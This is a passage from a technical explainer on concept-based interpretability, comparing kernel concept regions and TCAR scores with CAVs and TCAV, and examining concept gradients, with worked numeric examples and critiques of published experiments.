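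In experiments, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N in image classifiers, a small network for tabular data, the language models BERT and SmolLM2, and the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA. Computing time grew with the square of N for regions but linearly for CAVs. Doubling the negatives therefore roughly halves the variance of a region and quadruples the time to fit it.

### Rotating and rescaling the layer

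The coordinates of a layer are partly arbitrary. If someone rotates the layer's space and changes the head to undo the rotation, the network still computes the same function, so its explanations should stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR explanations do stay the same under any isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation, reflection or shift. The proof requires a radial kernel, whose value depends only on the distance between its two input points.

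An isometry leaves every distance unchanged, so every score of a radial kernel stays the same, and so does the density. The weights α stay the same because the examples enter the problem that determines them only through their kernel scores, and the constant b stays the same because it depends only on the weights and the kernel scores. For instance, turning the stripes square by 45 degrees moves the tiger centre to (1.41, 0), but its density is still 0.37.

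A linear support vector machine also has this property, because its boundary rotates and shifts with the examples. The result is therefore a reason to prefer radial kernels to others such as polynomial kernels, whose scores change when the layer's activations shift, but not a reason to prefer regions to CAVs.

The proof also assumes a fixed kernel width, but scikit-learn's default calculates the width from the pooled variance, which a shift can change. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of all four centres leaves the distances between them unchanged but lowers the default γ from 1/2 to 1/52. The density at the tiger centre then drops from 0.37 to 0.003. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the average representation first or by choosing γ from the distances.

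More seriously, the result does not cover rescaling a single dimension. Suppose the second coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size and the head multiplies it by ten to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but the tigers are now much closer to the lions, and with γ = ½ the density at the tiger centre falls to 0.009. Such changes are easy to make in networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the output. This kind of rescaling preserves linear separability but can change the relative distances between points, which the density depends on.

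The result also does not cover changes to the input, such as shifting a heartbeat recording slightly in time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) shows that concept explanations are guaranteed to stay the same after such a change only if the representation does too.

Newer kernel methods learn which directions matter instead of relying on plain distance. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses one of them, the Recursive Feature Machine, to detect and steer concepts in language models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses it to look for motivated reasoning in a model's activations. The kernel is

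κ(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L),

where L is the width and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. The method fits a predictor with the current M, computes the predictor's gradient at every example, and replaces M with the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. It then fits the predictor again. *Catching rationalization in the act* repeats this ten times.

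Learning the distance increases the weight of directions in which the prediction changes quickly and reduces the weight of irrelevant ones. This can also compensate for rescaling, because a dimension shrunk to a tenth of its size has a gradient ten times as steep. But it does not guarantee higher accuracy. In the comparison on language models described earlier, xRFM, a method from this family, did no better than a well-tuned linear classifier at the best layers.

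### Accuracy on digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared concept regions with CAVs on three networks. They trained one small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and another to tell normal from abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECG). They also fine-tuned Inception-v3, a large image classifier, to identify the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset.

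The digit concepts were loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. The heartbeat concepts were four kinds of abnormal beat, and the bird concepts were 112 visible attributes such as wing colour. The experiments used 200 positives and 200 negatives for each concept, drawn from the network's training data. A linear classifier and a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel were fitted to these examples at several layers, and both were tested on a balanced set of 100 examples from the test data. For the digits and heartbeats, this was repeated ten times with new samples.

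The region classifiers were clearly more accurate overall, and they did better on every digit and heartbeat concept. Their lead was largest in the layers closest to the output, where their accuracy also tended to be highest.

The digit and heartbeat experiments cover less variety than the number of concepts suggests. The digits 1, 4 and 7 have a vertical line and no curvature, and the reverse is true of the other seven, so these two concepts pose the same classification problem with the labels swapped. One kind of abnormal heartbeat made up only 0.7% of the training data. Crabbé and van der Schaar balanced the kinds by generating artificial examples, so many of the positives for that concept were probably artificial.

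In a repeat of the bird experiment with another image classifier, ResNet-50, the region classifiers averaged 89% ± 1% in the last hidden layer and the linear ones 87% ± 1%. If these margins are standard errors and the two averages are independent, the difference is 2 ± 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two kinds of classifier concept by concept would be a more sensitive test, because both worked on the same concepts.

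Two further experiments have no linear baseline. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, classifiers for the five grades of the disease reached 90 to 100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel there, so each of these regions is one side of a hyperplane. In a small network that rates film reviews, a classifier for positive adjectives reached 87% accuracy on 60 sentences. The negative examples came from a collection of poems, so the classifier may have learned to recognise poetry rather than the absence of positive adjectives.

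### Why the linear classifiers did worse

Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the growing gap to Cover's theorem. This explanation fits the digit and heartbeat networks, whose last hidden layers are narrow, but not the bird network, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions.

The ResNet-50 results also cast doubt on the explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this model on the same bird concepts, and its last hidden layer also has 2,048 dimensions, yet they report a smaller gap than for Inception-v3. The number of dimensions cannot account for this difference, but how the linear classifiers were trained might.

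The linear and region classifiers differed in how they were trained as well as in their kernels. The region classifiers are support vector classifiers, and the software finds their weights by solving an optimisation problem that has a single best value. For the linear classifiers, Crabbé and van der Schaar used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example and stops once the improvement becomes small. They left most of its settings at their defaults, and they describe tuning only the region classifiers.

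Wenkmann and Garreau's results suggest that this kind of training can be unreliable. They fitted CAVs in a middle layer of ResNet-50 with several methods, including gradient descent on the hinge loss, the default in scikit-learn's implementation. According to the curves they fitted, raising the number of random images from 10 to 300 reduced the variance of the hinge-loss CAVs by only about 37%, compared with 86% for logistic regression and 90% for regions. An unstable direction can still be accurate, since many hyperplanes can separate the same examples in a wide layer. But the instability makes a single CAV trained this way a poor guide to what a linear classifier can achieve.

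The language-model comparison in the previous section also suggests this, since tuning improved the linear classifier by about three points, more than the whole gap in ResNet-50. Settling the question for the bird data would require fitting support vector classifiers with linear and Gaussian kernels to the same examples and tuning both equally well.

### Later uses

Later researchers have mostly applied regions to new data without repeating this comparison. In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) collected images and texts for concepts from public databases such as Wikidata. They found that both CAVs and CARs were accurate and robust with these examples, and that related concepts had similar vectors and regions.

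Bíla and Farkaš fitted regions at every layer of a three-layer digit network and, like Crabbé and van der Schaar, found that accuracy rose towards the output. They also grouped the representations automatically and fitted regions to the resulting clusters, which were easier to detect than the human concepts. This is expected, because clustering groups nearby points and a Gaussian kernel also measures similarity by distance.

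Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, used regions to influence training instead of explaining a finished network. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs with added artificial markers that matched the diagnosis. To steer the networks away from the markers, they added a training term based on a medical concept. They then tested the networks with the markers swapped. Of the four concept representations they tried, ordinary CAVs from a linear classifier gave the most reliable improvement, ahead of regions.

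However, this is not a clean test of regions, because the term for regions depended on distance to the border, while vectors could also use a term based on angles, which worked slightly better on a simpler dataset. Corbetta and colleagues also had only 128 pairs of positive and negative images, fewer than the 200 at which accuracy levelled off for the digits.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines concept regions in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, without fitting a kernel classifier. It uses ten concepts, with 50 prompts for each. The activations for each concept formed a compact cluster, with "horse", "pony" and "donkey" close together and "castle" far away. This supports the idea that a concept can occupy a limited region of a layer's activation space. But the prompts for different concepts differed only in the concept word, and more varied prompts could spread each cluster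 out.

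## Explaining predictions with concept regions

An analyst can use a fitted region to check whether a concept is present in any single input. Crabbé and van der Schaar use such regions to compute three things: a score that relates a class to a concept, a score for the overlap between two concepts, and a map of the input features that make a concept detectable. They present the class score as the counterpart of the TCAV score.

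### The TCAR score of a class

The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples whose representations lie inside the concept's region:

TCAR score = (number of class examples inside the region) / (number of class examples).

In the stripes example, the region consists of the two quadrants where h₁h₂ is positive. If each kind of animal stays in its own quadrant, tigers and zebras both score 1, and lions and cows both score 0. The mix of tigers and zebras among the positive examples, which could reverse the TCAV scores, has little effect on these scores.

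The score inherits the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier detects the concept in a share t of the examples that have it, and wrongly detects it in a share u of those that don't. If a share p of a class really has the concept, then on average

TCAR score = t·p + u·(1 − p).

With t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, a class scores 0.14 if 5% of its examples have the concept, and about two thirds of that score comes from false alarms. Even a fairly accurate region can therefore give a misleading score for a rare concept.

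### The overlap between two concepts

To compare two concepts, Crabbé and van der Schaar run a set of examples through the network and calculate

overlap = (number of examples inside both regions) / (number of examples inside at least one).

This ratio is called the Jaccard index. It is 0 if the regions share no examples and 1 if they contain exactly the same ones. It doesn't show whether one concept contains the other, because swapping the two concepts leaves the ratio unchanged. It also depends on how common the concepts are. Two unrelated concepts that are each present in half the examples have an index of 1/3, since a quarter of the examples have both and three quarters have at least one.

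For the digit network, the concepts "loop" and "curvature" overlapped. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network relates concepts that tend to appear together, but the labels alone would produce this result. They count 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 as having a loop, and all five are among the seven digits with curvature. If all digits are equally common, two regions without any errors would have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. The score is therefore evidence about the network only where it differs from the value implied by the labels.

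### Attributing the density to input features

An analyst may want to know whether a network detects stripes in the part of a zebra photograph that shows them. Attribution methods score each input feature, such as a pixel, by its contribution to a function's output. Analysts usually apply these methods to a class output, but Crabbé and van der Schaar apply them to ρ(g(x)), the concept density at the input's representation.

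The support vector classifier does not work for this, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the border. The gradient is zero on both sides and undefined at the jump, so a gradient-based method would give every pixel a contribution of zero.

A density built only from the support vectors would be smooth and quicker to compute. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this first, but the attributions often vanished, probably because a Gaussian kernel falls off quickly with distance. The density and its gradient are therefore both close to zero unless a support vector is nearby. Support vectors tend to lie near the border, so an example in the middle of a cluster can be far from all of them. With γ = ½, a support vector at distance 3 has a kernel score of 0.011, while an ordinary example at distance 0.5 has a score of 0.88. The classifier's score before the jump, f(h), would have the same weakness,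 since it is also a sum over the support vectors plus a constant.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore let every concept example contribute to the density. They keep the computation manageable by using at most 250 examples per side and storing the examples' representations.

Some attribution methods have a property called completeness: the contributions add up to the function's output minus a baseline value. Integrated Gradients, the method used in the experiments, starts from an input x̄ that should contain no information and moves in a straight line to x, adding up the gradient along the way. Applied to the density, it gives contributions a₁ to a_n that satisfy

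a₁ + … + a_n = ρ(g(x)) − ρ(g(x̄)).

This needs no separate proof, because ρ(g(x)) is also a function that outputs a single number. A feature with a positive contribution moves the example towards the concept's positive examples, and one with a negative contribution moves it towards the negative examples.

In the stripes example, the two coordinates are the input features and the origin, where the density is 0, is the baseline. The tiger centre (1, 1) has a density of 0.374, and by symmetry each coordinate contributes 0.187. At the lion centre (1, −1), each contributes −0.187. The first coordinate is 1 in both cases, but its contribution changes sign because the concept depends on the two coordinates together. At the far corner (3, 3), where the density is almost zero, the contributions add up to only 0.009.

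These attributions explain why the layer detects stripes, but not why the network predicts "tiger". Vielhaben and colleagues apply completeness to a different sum, in which the contributions of all the concepts add up to the class output, apart from a constant. This connects the concepts to the prediction, but it requires every operation after the layer to be linear.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a black image for the digits, a constant zero signal for the heartbeats and a heavily blurred copy of each photograph for the birds. The blurred copy keeps the bird's rough colours, so the attributions may understate concepts such as wing colour.

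### Testing the attributions

Crabbé and van der Schaar require that a concept's attributions differ from the ordinary attributions for the class probability, and that the attributions for two concepts be correlated only if similar features identify both concepts. The test on the birds covered six concepts and 600 images.

The correlation with ordinary attributions was below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. Most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated or uncorrelated. Two exceptions were loop and curvature in the digits, at 0.71, and striped and solid backs in the birds. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the second correlation as negative but print it as 0.86, presumably leaving out a minus sign. Both correlations make sense, since loops are curved and an observer identifies either pattern by looking at the bird's back.

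The first requirement is a weak test because attributions for almost any function other than the class probability would satisfy it, even if the function were useless. Low correlations are also not clearly desirable, because if a network relies heavily on a concept, the pixels that reveal the concept should matter for the prediction too. Comparing the maps with the known position of a concept in each image would be more informative.

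### Agreement with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the TCAR scores by comparing them with the share of each class's examples that have the concept, according to human annotations. They calculated TCAR and TCAV scores at the last hidden layer for every class-concept pair, using the whole test set. The table gives the correlation of each type of score with the annotated share.

| Dataset | Pairs of class and concept | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
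|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR does much better on all three, although the heartbeat result is based on only eight pairs. Crabbé and van der Schaar also give examples of apparent mistakes by TCAV, which associated American crows with yellow wings and failed to associate the digit 2 with curvature. They conclude from TCAR that the networks had learned the concepts properly, whereas an analyst who saw only the TCAV scores might conclude that they had not.

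Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran two tests with altered images. In the first, they changed each pixel of a digit image by at most 0.1, choosing the changes that shifted the network's prediction the most. The correlation for TCAR was 0.99 with no altered images, 0.97 when half the test images were altered and 0.90 when all were. In the second, they cut out the birds and placed them on random backgrounds, which lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.82.

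Concept classifiers' outputs can also change when a heartbeat recording is shifted in time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, averaging the outputs over many shifted copies reduced this problem, and concept regions required fewer copies than CAVs.

### Overlap is not sensitivity

The main objection to TCAR is that it measures where a class's examples lie, not whether the output depends on the concept. The calculation uses the feature extractor, the concept examples and the class labels, but not the head. Replacing the head with one that returns the same number for every image would leave every TCAR score unchanged, even though no concept could then affect the output.

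Suppose a third of the husky photographs in a dataset show snow, and snow raises the network's husky output in every photograph. An accurate region for snow gives a TCAR score of about 0.33, while the TCAV score should be 1. Suppose also that all the huskies have fur, but the network ignores it because the other animals have fur too. The TCAR score for fur is 1, while the TCAV score should be near 0.5, which *α-TCAV* describes as the value for a neutral influence. In both cases, TCAR correctly measures the share of husky photographs that show the concept, but only TCAV measures how the concept affects the prediction.

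*α-TCAV* separates two questions that CAVs help answer. The accuracy of the concept classifier shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivities show whether the network uses it for its predictions. TCAR addresses the first question, even though Crabbé and van der Schaar present it as a replacement for the TCAV score, which addresses the second.

The comparison with human labels therefore favors TCAR, because TCAR estimates the true share of examples with a concept and TCAV was not designed to. By the formula above, the TCAR score rises linearly with the true share p as long as the error rates are the same for every class and concept. Apart from sampling noise, the correlation would then be 1 even for a poor classifier with t = 0.6 and u = 0.4. A high correlation therefore shows that the classifier's errors are either small or similar across classes and concepts, which adds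 little to the accuracy results.

TCAV, by contrast, can score badly even when it works perfectly. The heartbeat network has two classes, normal and abnormal, and the four concepts are kinds of abnormal beat. Each kind should raise the abnormal output, so a sensible TCAV result would be 1 for all four concepts in the abnormal class and 0 in the normal class. If the four kinds made up 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of the abnormal beats, the correlation between these ideal scores and the true shares would be only 0.75, almost the same as the 0.74 in the table.

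There is also a mathematical reason why TCAV does not follow the shares here. Suppose that only a linear head and the usual conversion to probabilities follow the layer. If a₁ and a₂ are the head's weight vectors for the two classes and p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities, the gradient of the first probability is

p₁p₂(a₁ − a₂).

The gradient points in the same direction for every input, though its length varies. The sensitivity to a fixed CAV therefore always has the same sign, so each TCAV score is either 0 or 1 (unless the sensitivity is exactly zero). This may be why TCAV failed to reflect the rarity of some kinds of beat, a failure that Crabbé and van der Schaar count in favour of TCAR.

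TCAV's low correlation may still partly reflect real faults. Its linear classifiers were less accurate than the region classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau also show that a TCAV score can keep varying between runs, however many examples the analyst uses, if some inputs have zero sensitivity. The experiment cannot separate these faults from the difference in what the two scores measure. A fairer experiment would compare TCAR with the share of class examples on the concept side of the linear boundary. Both scores would then estimate the same quantity, and any difference would come from the classifiers.

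The distinction matters because networks often contain information that they do not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, warns that later layers may never use a property that a classifier can read accurately from an earlier one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites an experiment in which BERT's performance at language modelling hardly changed after researchers removed the information that a classifier used to identify parts of speech.

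The test with altered digits illustrates the same problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose the alterations to change the network's predictions as much as possible. If the predictions did change while the TCAR scores stayed nearly the same, the scores did not explain the predictions. They present the stable correlation as evidence of robustness, which it is if TCAR is supposed to describe the digits.

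Vielhaben and colleagues similarly object that the kernel approach does not quantify how relevant a concept is to the prediction, and that it can only verify concepts the user has defined in advance. The first objection is correct for TCAR, but they overlook a proposal in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix that combines the density with the head. The second applies equally to ordinary CAVs.

In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a self-explaining neural network, which computes its output as a sum of learned components, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the input. They compared the weights of five components with the densities of the four digit concepts. One weight had a correlation of 0.71 with the density for vertical lines, another 0.71 with horizontal lines, and a third 0.57 with loops. The other two matched none of the concepts well. Because the weights enter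 the output directly, this comparison links the densities to the network's calculation more closely than TCAR does. Still, the digit determines whether each concept is present, so a weight that is high for 1, 4 and 7 would correlate with vertical lines regardless of which image features it depends on.

### The prostate-cancer case

In their main application, Crabbé and van der Schaar test whether a network has rediscovered medical knowledge. The data cover 171,942 men in the United States diagnosed with prostate cancer that had not spread. The network predicts whether each man died of the disease, using his age, a blood test result, the clinical stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks.

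Doctors combine the two Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5, where a higher grade means that the cancer is more likely to spread. Crabbé and van der Schaar treated each grade as a concept, with 250 positive and 250 negative patients, and examined the last hidden layer. They report three findings:

- The classifiers for the five grades reached 90 to 100% accuracy on new patients.
- The TCAR scores associated higher grades with death from the disease.
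- The Gleason scores were the most important features overall in the density attributions.

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network implicitly identifies the grades, in line with the medical literature. The network never received the grades, but it received both Gleason scores, which determine the grade by a simple rule. For example, a first score of 3 and a second of 4 give grade 2, while 4 and 3 give grade 3. The classifiers could therefore be accurate even if the hidden layer only passes on the Gleason scores. To show that the network learned the grades from training on deaths, Crabbé and van der Schaar would have to compare these classifiers with ones fitted to the raw inputs or to an untrained copy of the network.

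The TCAR scores have the same limitation. Men who die of prostate cancer have higher grades on average, so any layer whose activations accurately predict the grades would give similar scores, whether or not the head uses them. The attributions are also unsurprising, because the grade is a function of the Gleason scores.

Because the classifiers used a linear kernel, the case also provides little evidence about curved regions. But a linear kernel gives each grade a single direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar could have computed ordinary conceptual sensitivities and checked whether the predicted risk of death rises along the direction for grade 5. That would have tested more directly whether the prediction depends on the grade.

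### A local direction from the density

The appendix proposal restores sensitivity by replacing the fixed vector w with the gradient of the concept density. This gradient, ∇ρ(h), points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and Crabbé and van der Schaar call it a local concept activation vector. The sensitivity of a class output to the concept becomes

S(x) = ∇ρ(h)·∇l(h), with h = g(x).

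With a linear kernel, ∇ρ(h) is the same at every h and equals the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives, which is one standard way to compute a CAV. The gradient varies with h if the kernel is Gaussian.

For the stripes example with γ = ½, differentiating the density gives the first entry of the local direction as

2 exp(−(h₁² + h₂² + 2)/2) × sinh(h₂) × (cosh(h₁) − h₁ sinh(h₁)).

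The second entry is the same with h₁ and h₂ swapped. At (0.5, 0.5) the exponential is 0.287, sinh(0.5) is 0.521 and the last bracket is 0.867, so both entries are about 0.26. The tiger output is h₁ + h₂, with gradient (1, 1), and the zebra output is −h₁ − h₂, with gradient (−1, −1).

| Point | Density | Local direction | Tiger sensitivity | Zebra sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16 | (0.26, 0.26) | 0.52 | −0.52 |
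| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.16 | (−0.26, −0.26) | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Tiger centre (1, 1) | 0.37 | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.35 | (−0.14, −0.14) | −0.28 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, more of the concept raises the tiger output on the tigers' side and the zebra output on the zebras' side. No single vector could produce both results, because the two local directions are exact opposites. The calculation also includes the head again, so a head whose output doesn't depend on its input would give a sensitivity of zero everywhere.

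The last row shows a weakness. The point (1.5, 1.5) is well inside the region and has a higher tiger output than the tiger centre (3 compared with 2), but its tiger sensitivity is negative. This is because the density peaks at about (1.2, 1.2), and beyond that point its gradient points back towards the examples. The gradient points to where the positives are most concentrated relative to the negatives, which is not always where the concept is stronger.

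This could distort a score for a whole class. If a class's examples lie evenly around a symmetrical peak and the head is linear, the gradient has opposite signs on opposite sides of the peak. About half the sensitivities would then be positive, so a score that measures the fraction of positive sensitivities would be near 0.5 no matter how strongly the output depends on the concept.

One possible remedy is to divide the average closeness to the positives by the average closeness to the negatives, instead of subtracting, and to use the gradient of the ratio's logarithm. In the stripes example, this gives a direction of about (1, 1) at the point (1.5, 1.5), so the tiger sensitivity is positive again.

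Crabbé and van der Schaar define the local sensitivity but report no experiment with it, and Crabbé's published code has no script for one. It is therefore unknown how often the reversal occurs in real layers, or how much the direction depends on the kernel's width. A very narrow kernel would make the gradient depend on whichever example is closest.

The proposal also needs testing on networks whose use of a concept is known. For example, a researcher could train one network to rely on a concept and another to ignore it, then check whether the local sensitivities distinguish the two. The TCAR results cannot replace this test, because they use neither the density's gradient nor the head.

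## Concept gradients through nonlinear concept predictors

A concept gradient (CG) estimates how fast a class output changes as the amount of a concept increases. Like the TCAR score, it relies on a nonlinear concept classifier, but it also uses the head, so it can show whether a prediction depends on the concept. Bai and colleagues proposed the method in an August 2022 preprint. The published version, *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023), keeps the formula but replaces the main results with considerably different numbers.

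### From the chain rule to the pseudo-inverse

Suppose a layer has only one number, h, and both the class output l and the amount of the concept c depend on it. As long as c′(h) is not zero, the chain rule gives

dl/dc = l′(h) / c′(h).

If the output is l = 6h and the concept is c = h², both derivatives with respect to h equal 6 at h = 3, so the output rises at a rate of 1 per unit of the concept. Substituting h = √c gives l = 6√c, which also has a slope of 1 at c = 9.

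In a layer with many dimensions, the amount of the concept no longer determines h. Many small movements raise the concept by the same amount, and they can affect the output differently. Bai and colleagues describe all of them in a theorem. Let r(t) be a smooth path through the layer along which the amount of the concept is exactly t, so that c(r(t)) = t. Its rate of change is then

r′ = ∇c/‖∇c‖² + u,

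where ‖∇c‖ is the length of the concept's gradient and u is some vector perpendicular to that gradient. To see why, differentiate c(r(t)) = t, which gives ∇c·r′ = 1. This equation fixes the part of r′ that is parallel to ∇c and leaves the perpendicular part free.

Bai and colleagues set u to zero, which gives the smallest movement that adds one unit of the concept. The remaining vector, ∇c/‖∇c‖², is the pseudo-inverse of ∇c, a substitute for 1/c′ that also works for vectors and matrices with no ordinary inverse. Its dot product with the gradient of the class output is the concept gradient:

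CG = ∇c·∇l / ‖∇c‖².

Their papers use f for the model and g for the concept predictor, so there the formula reads ∇g·∇f/‖∇g‖².

If the output depends on the layer only through the concept, ∇l is parallel to ∇c, so the choice of u makes no difference and the concept gradient is the exact derivative. Otherwise, the result depends on u. In Bai and colleagues' example, the layer's two coordinates are colour and shape, and the output is colour minus shape. Adding one unit of colour raises the output by 1 if shape stays fixed, but by 1 − α if the movement also adds α units of shape. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest movement because it keeps the other factors fixed.

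It does so in this example because colour and shape are perpendicular, but training does not guarantee this. Suppose colour is h₁ + h₂ and shape is h₂, so the output, h₁, is colour minus shape. The smallest movement that adds one unit of colour is (½, ½), which also adds half a unit of shape. The concept gradient is therefore ½, although adding one unit of colour with shape held fixed would raise the output by 1.

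*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to larger changes. Its method edits a representation until a concept classifier's outputs match the values a user wants, with a penalty for moving far from the original. The rest of the network then computes a new prediction from the edited representation. This does not assume that a gradient remains accurate over a long distance, but which edit counts as smallest still depends on how distance is measured in that layer.

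For a linear predictor c(h) = w·h + b, the gradient of c is w everywhere, and the concept gradient is w·∇l/‖w‖². The conceptual sensitivity of a CAV is the same dot product divided by ‖w‖. The two therefore have the same sign, and the share of a class's examples with a positive concept gradient equals the TCAV score.

The published version describes the dot product of two gradients as a measure of correlation and the concept gradient as a step towards a causal explanation. But the concept gradient is just that dot product divided by a positive number, which can't turn a measure of correlation into a causal one. Both quantities describe what happens when the representation moves along ∇c, and neither shows that adding stripes to a photograph would move it that way.

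### The stripes example

In the stripes square, the function c(h) = h₁h₂ detects stripes without error. Its gradient is (h₂, h₁), which changes from one animal to the next.

| Class | Centre | Gradient of the concept | Gradient of the class's own output | Concept gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 |
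| Cow | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

More stripes raise the tiger and zebra outputs and lower the lion and cow outputs, each measured at its own centre. As with the gradient of the concept density, no single vector could produce both the tiger's result and the zebra's. A small step from (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.05) confirms the tiger's value, raising the product from 1 to about 1.10 and the tiger output from 2 to 2.10.

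At (1.5, 1.5), where the gradient of the concept density pointed back towards the examples, the concept gradient for the tiger is still positive, at 0.67. It stays positive because the product keeps growing away from the origin, whereas a trained predictor could level off or decrease where it had no training examples.

### Units and coordinates

Bai and colleagues use a small network to show why the formula divides by the squared length. The network computes y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, and the two concepts are its inputs, x₀ and x₁. The hidden layer scales the first input down to h₀ = 0.01x₀ and leaves the second unchanged as h₁ = x₁. The concepts are therefore c₀ = 100h₀ and c₁ = h₁, and the output is y = 10h₀ + h₁.

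| Concept | Gradient of the concept | Dot product with ∇y = (10, 1) | Divided by length (CAV) | Divided by squared length (CG) | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | (100, 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The CAV's scaling makes the first concept look ten times as important as the second, when the reverse is true.

Bai and colleagues add that the concept gradient is correct here whichever layer the analyst chooses, but this depends on each concept using a single coordinate. In the stripes example, rescaling can change the concept gradient's sign. At the point (1, 2), the gradient of the concept is (2, 1) and that of the lion output is (1, −1), so the concept gradient is 1/5. If we shrink the second coordinate to a tenth of its size and let the head compensate, as in the earlier rescaling of the square, the two gradients become (2, 10) and (1, −10), and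 the concept gradient becomes −98/104, or about −0.94. The sign changes because the smallest movement that changes the concept by a given amount in the new coordinates corresponds to a different movement in the old ones.

Choosing a better family of predictors doesn't solve this problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* examines which families of nonlinear classifiers remain unchanged as a family under any affine change of coordinates, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift. Quadratic functions, such as h₁h₂, are one such family because they remain quadratic. The concept gradient still changes, however, because it depends on distances in the layer. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the representation and suggest an invariant method as future work.

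The size of a concept gradient also depends on the concept's units, since doubling c halves the gradient. The units are clear for a physical quantity such as the perimeter of a cell, but for a concept with yes-or-no labels they depend on the classifier. If a classifier is 99% sure that an image shows stripes, its probability changes only 0.0099 times as fast as the underlying score, the logit, so a concept gradient per unit of probability would be about 101 times as large as one per unit of logit. The sizes of two concept gradients can therefore be compared only if their predictors use similar scales.

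### Joint and separate attribution

With several concepts, an analyst can apply the formula to each one separately or take the pseudo-inverse of all their gradients together. If the gradients are linearly independent, the joint version finds the smallest movement that raises one concept by one unit and leaves the others unchanged.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the difference with y = x₀ + x₁ and the overlapping concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The gradient of y is (1, 1), and those of the concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The separate scores are

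- c₀: 1/1 = 1
- c₁: (1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.01) = 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09.

Both versions of the paper print 1.01 for the second score, which is the denominator rather than the result.

The joint scores are −9 and 10, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. Adding one unit of c₀ without changing c₁ requires x₁ to fall by 10, so y changes by 1 − 10 = −9. The negative score is correct, but few people would ask about the effect it measures. The two concepts are so similar that changing one alone requires a large movement in an unusual direction.

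Separate scores have the opposite weakness. If two concepts overlap, each concept's score includes some of the other's effect. In the earlier example with colour h₁ + h₂, shape h₂ and output h₁, the joint method gives the correct 1 for colour and −1 for shape, while the separate method gives ½ and 0. Joint attribution therefore suits a short list of distinct concepts better than a long list of overlapping ones.

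### Training the predictor and choosing a layer

The formula needs a differentiable concept predictor that takes the same representation as the head. Users who have a formula for the concept can use it as the predictor. Otherwise, Bai and colleagues copy the model and fine-tune the copy on labelled examples to predict the concept. The layers before the chosen layer stay frozen, so both networks receive identical representations.

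The concept predictor starts as a copy of the model to keep the two networks similar. A layer may contain several independent clues to the same concept. If the model relies on one clue and the predictor on another, their gradients can be nearly perpendicular, and the concept gradient will be close to zero even if the concept matters. Starting from the model's weights makes it more likely that both networks use the same clue.

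The same concern guides the choice of layer. The layer should contain enough information to predict the concept but as little else as possible. The preprint expresses this as minimising the information left in the layer once the concepts are known, on condition that the layer has kept everything the input contains about them. In practice, the search goes backwards through the network:

1. Copy the model and freeze all its weights.
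2. Unfreeze the last layer, train it on the concept labels until it converges, and measure its accuracy on validation images.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it and repeat.
4. Stop when unfreezing another layer no longer improves accuracy, and compute the concept gradients there.

In the preprint, concept gradients generally gave their best results at the point where accuracy stopped rising, in all three networks tested. In the published version, however, the best results came from the penultimate representation, and fine-tuning earlier layers could improve concept prediction without improving the attribution. The best point in ResNet-50 was also one block closer to the output than in the preprint. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing where to start the search, but it isn't enough to determine which layer gives the most faithful gradients.

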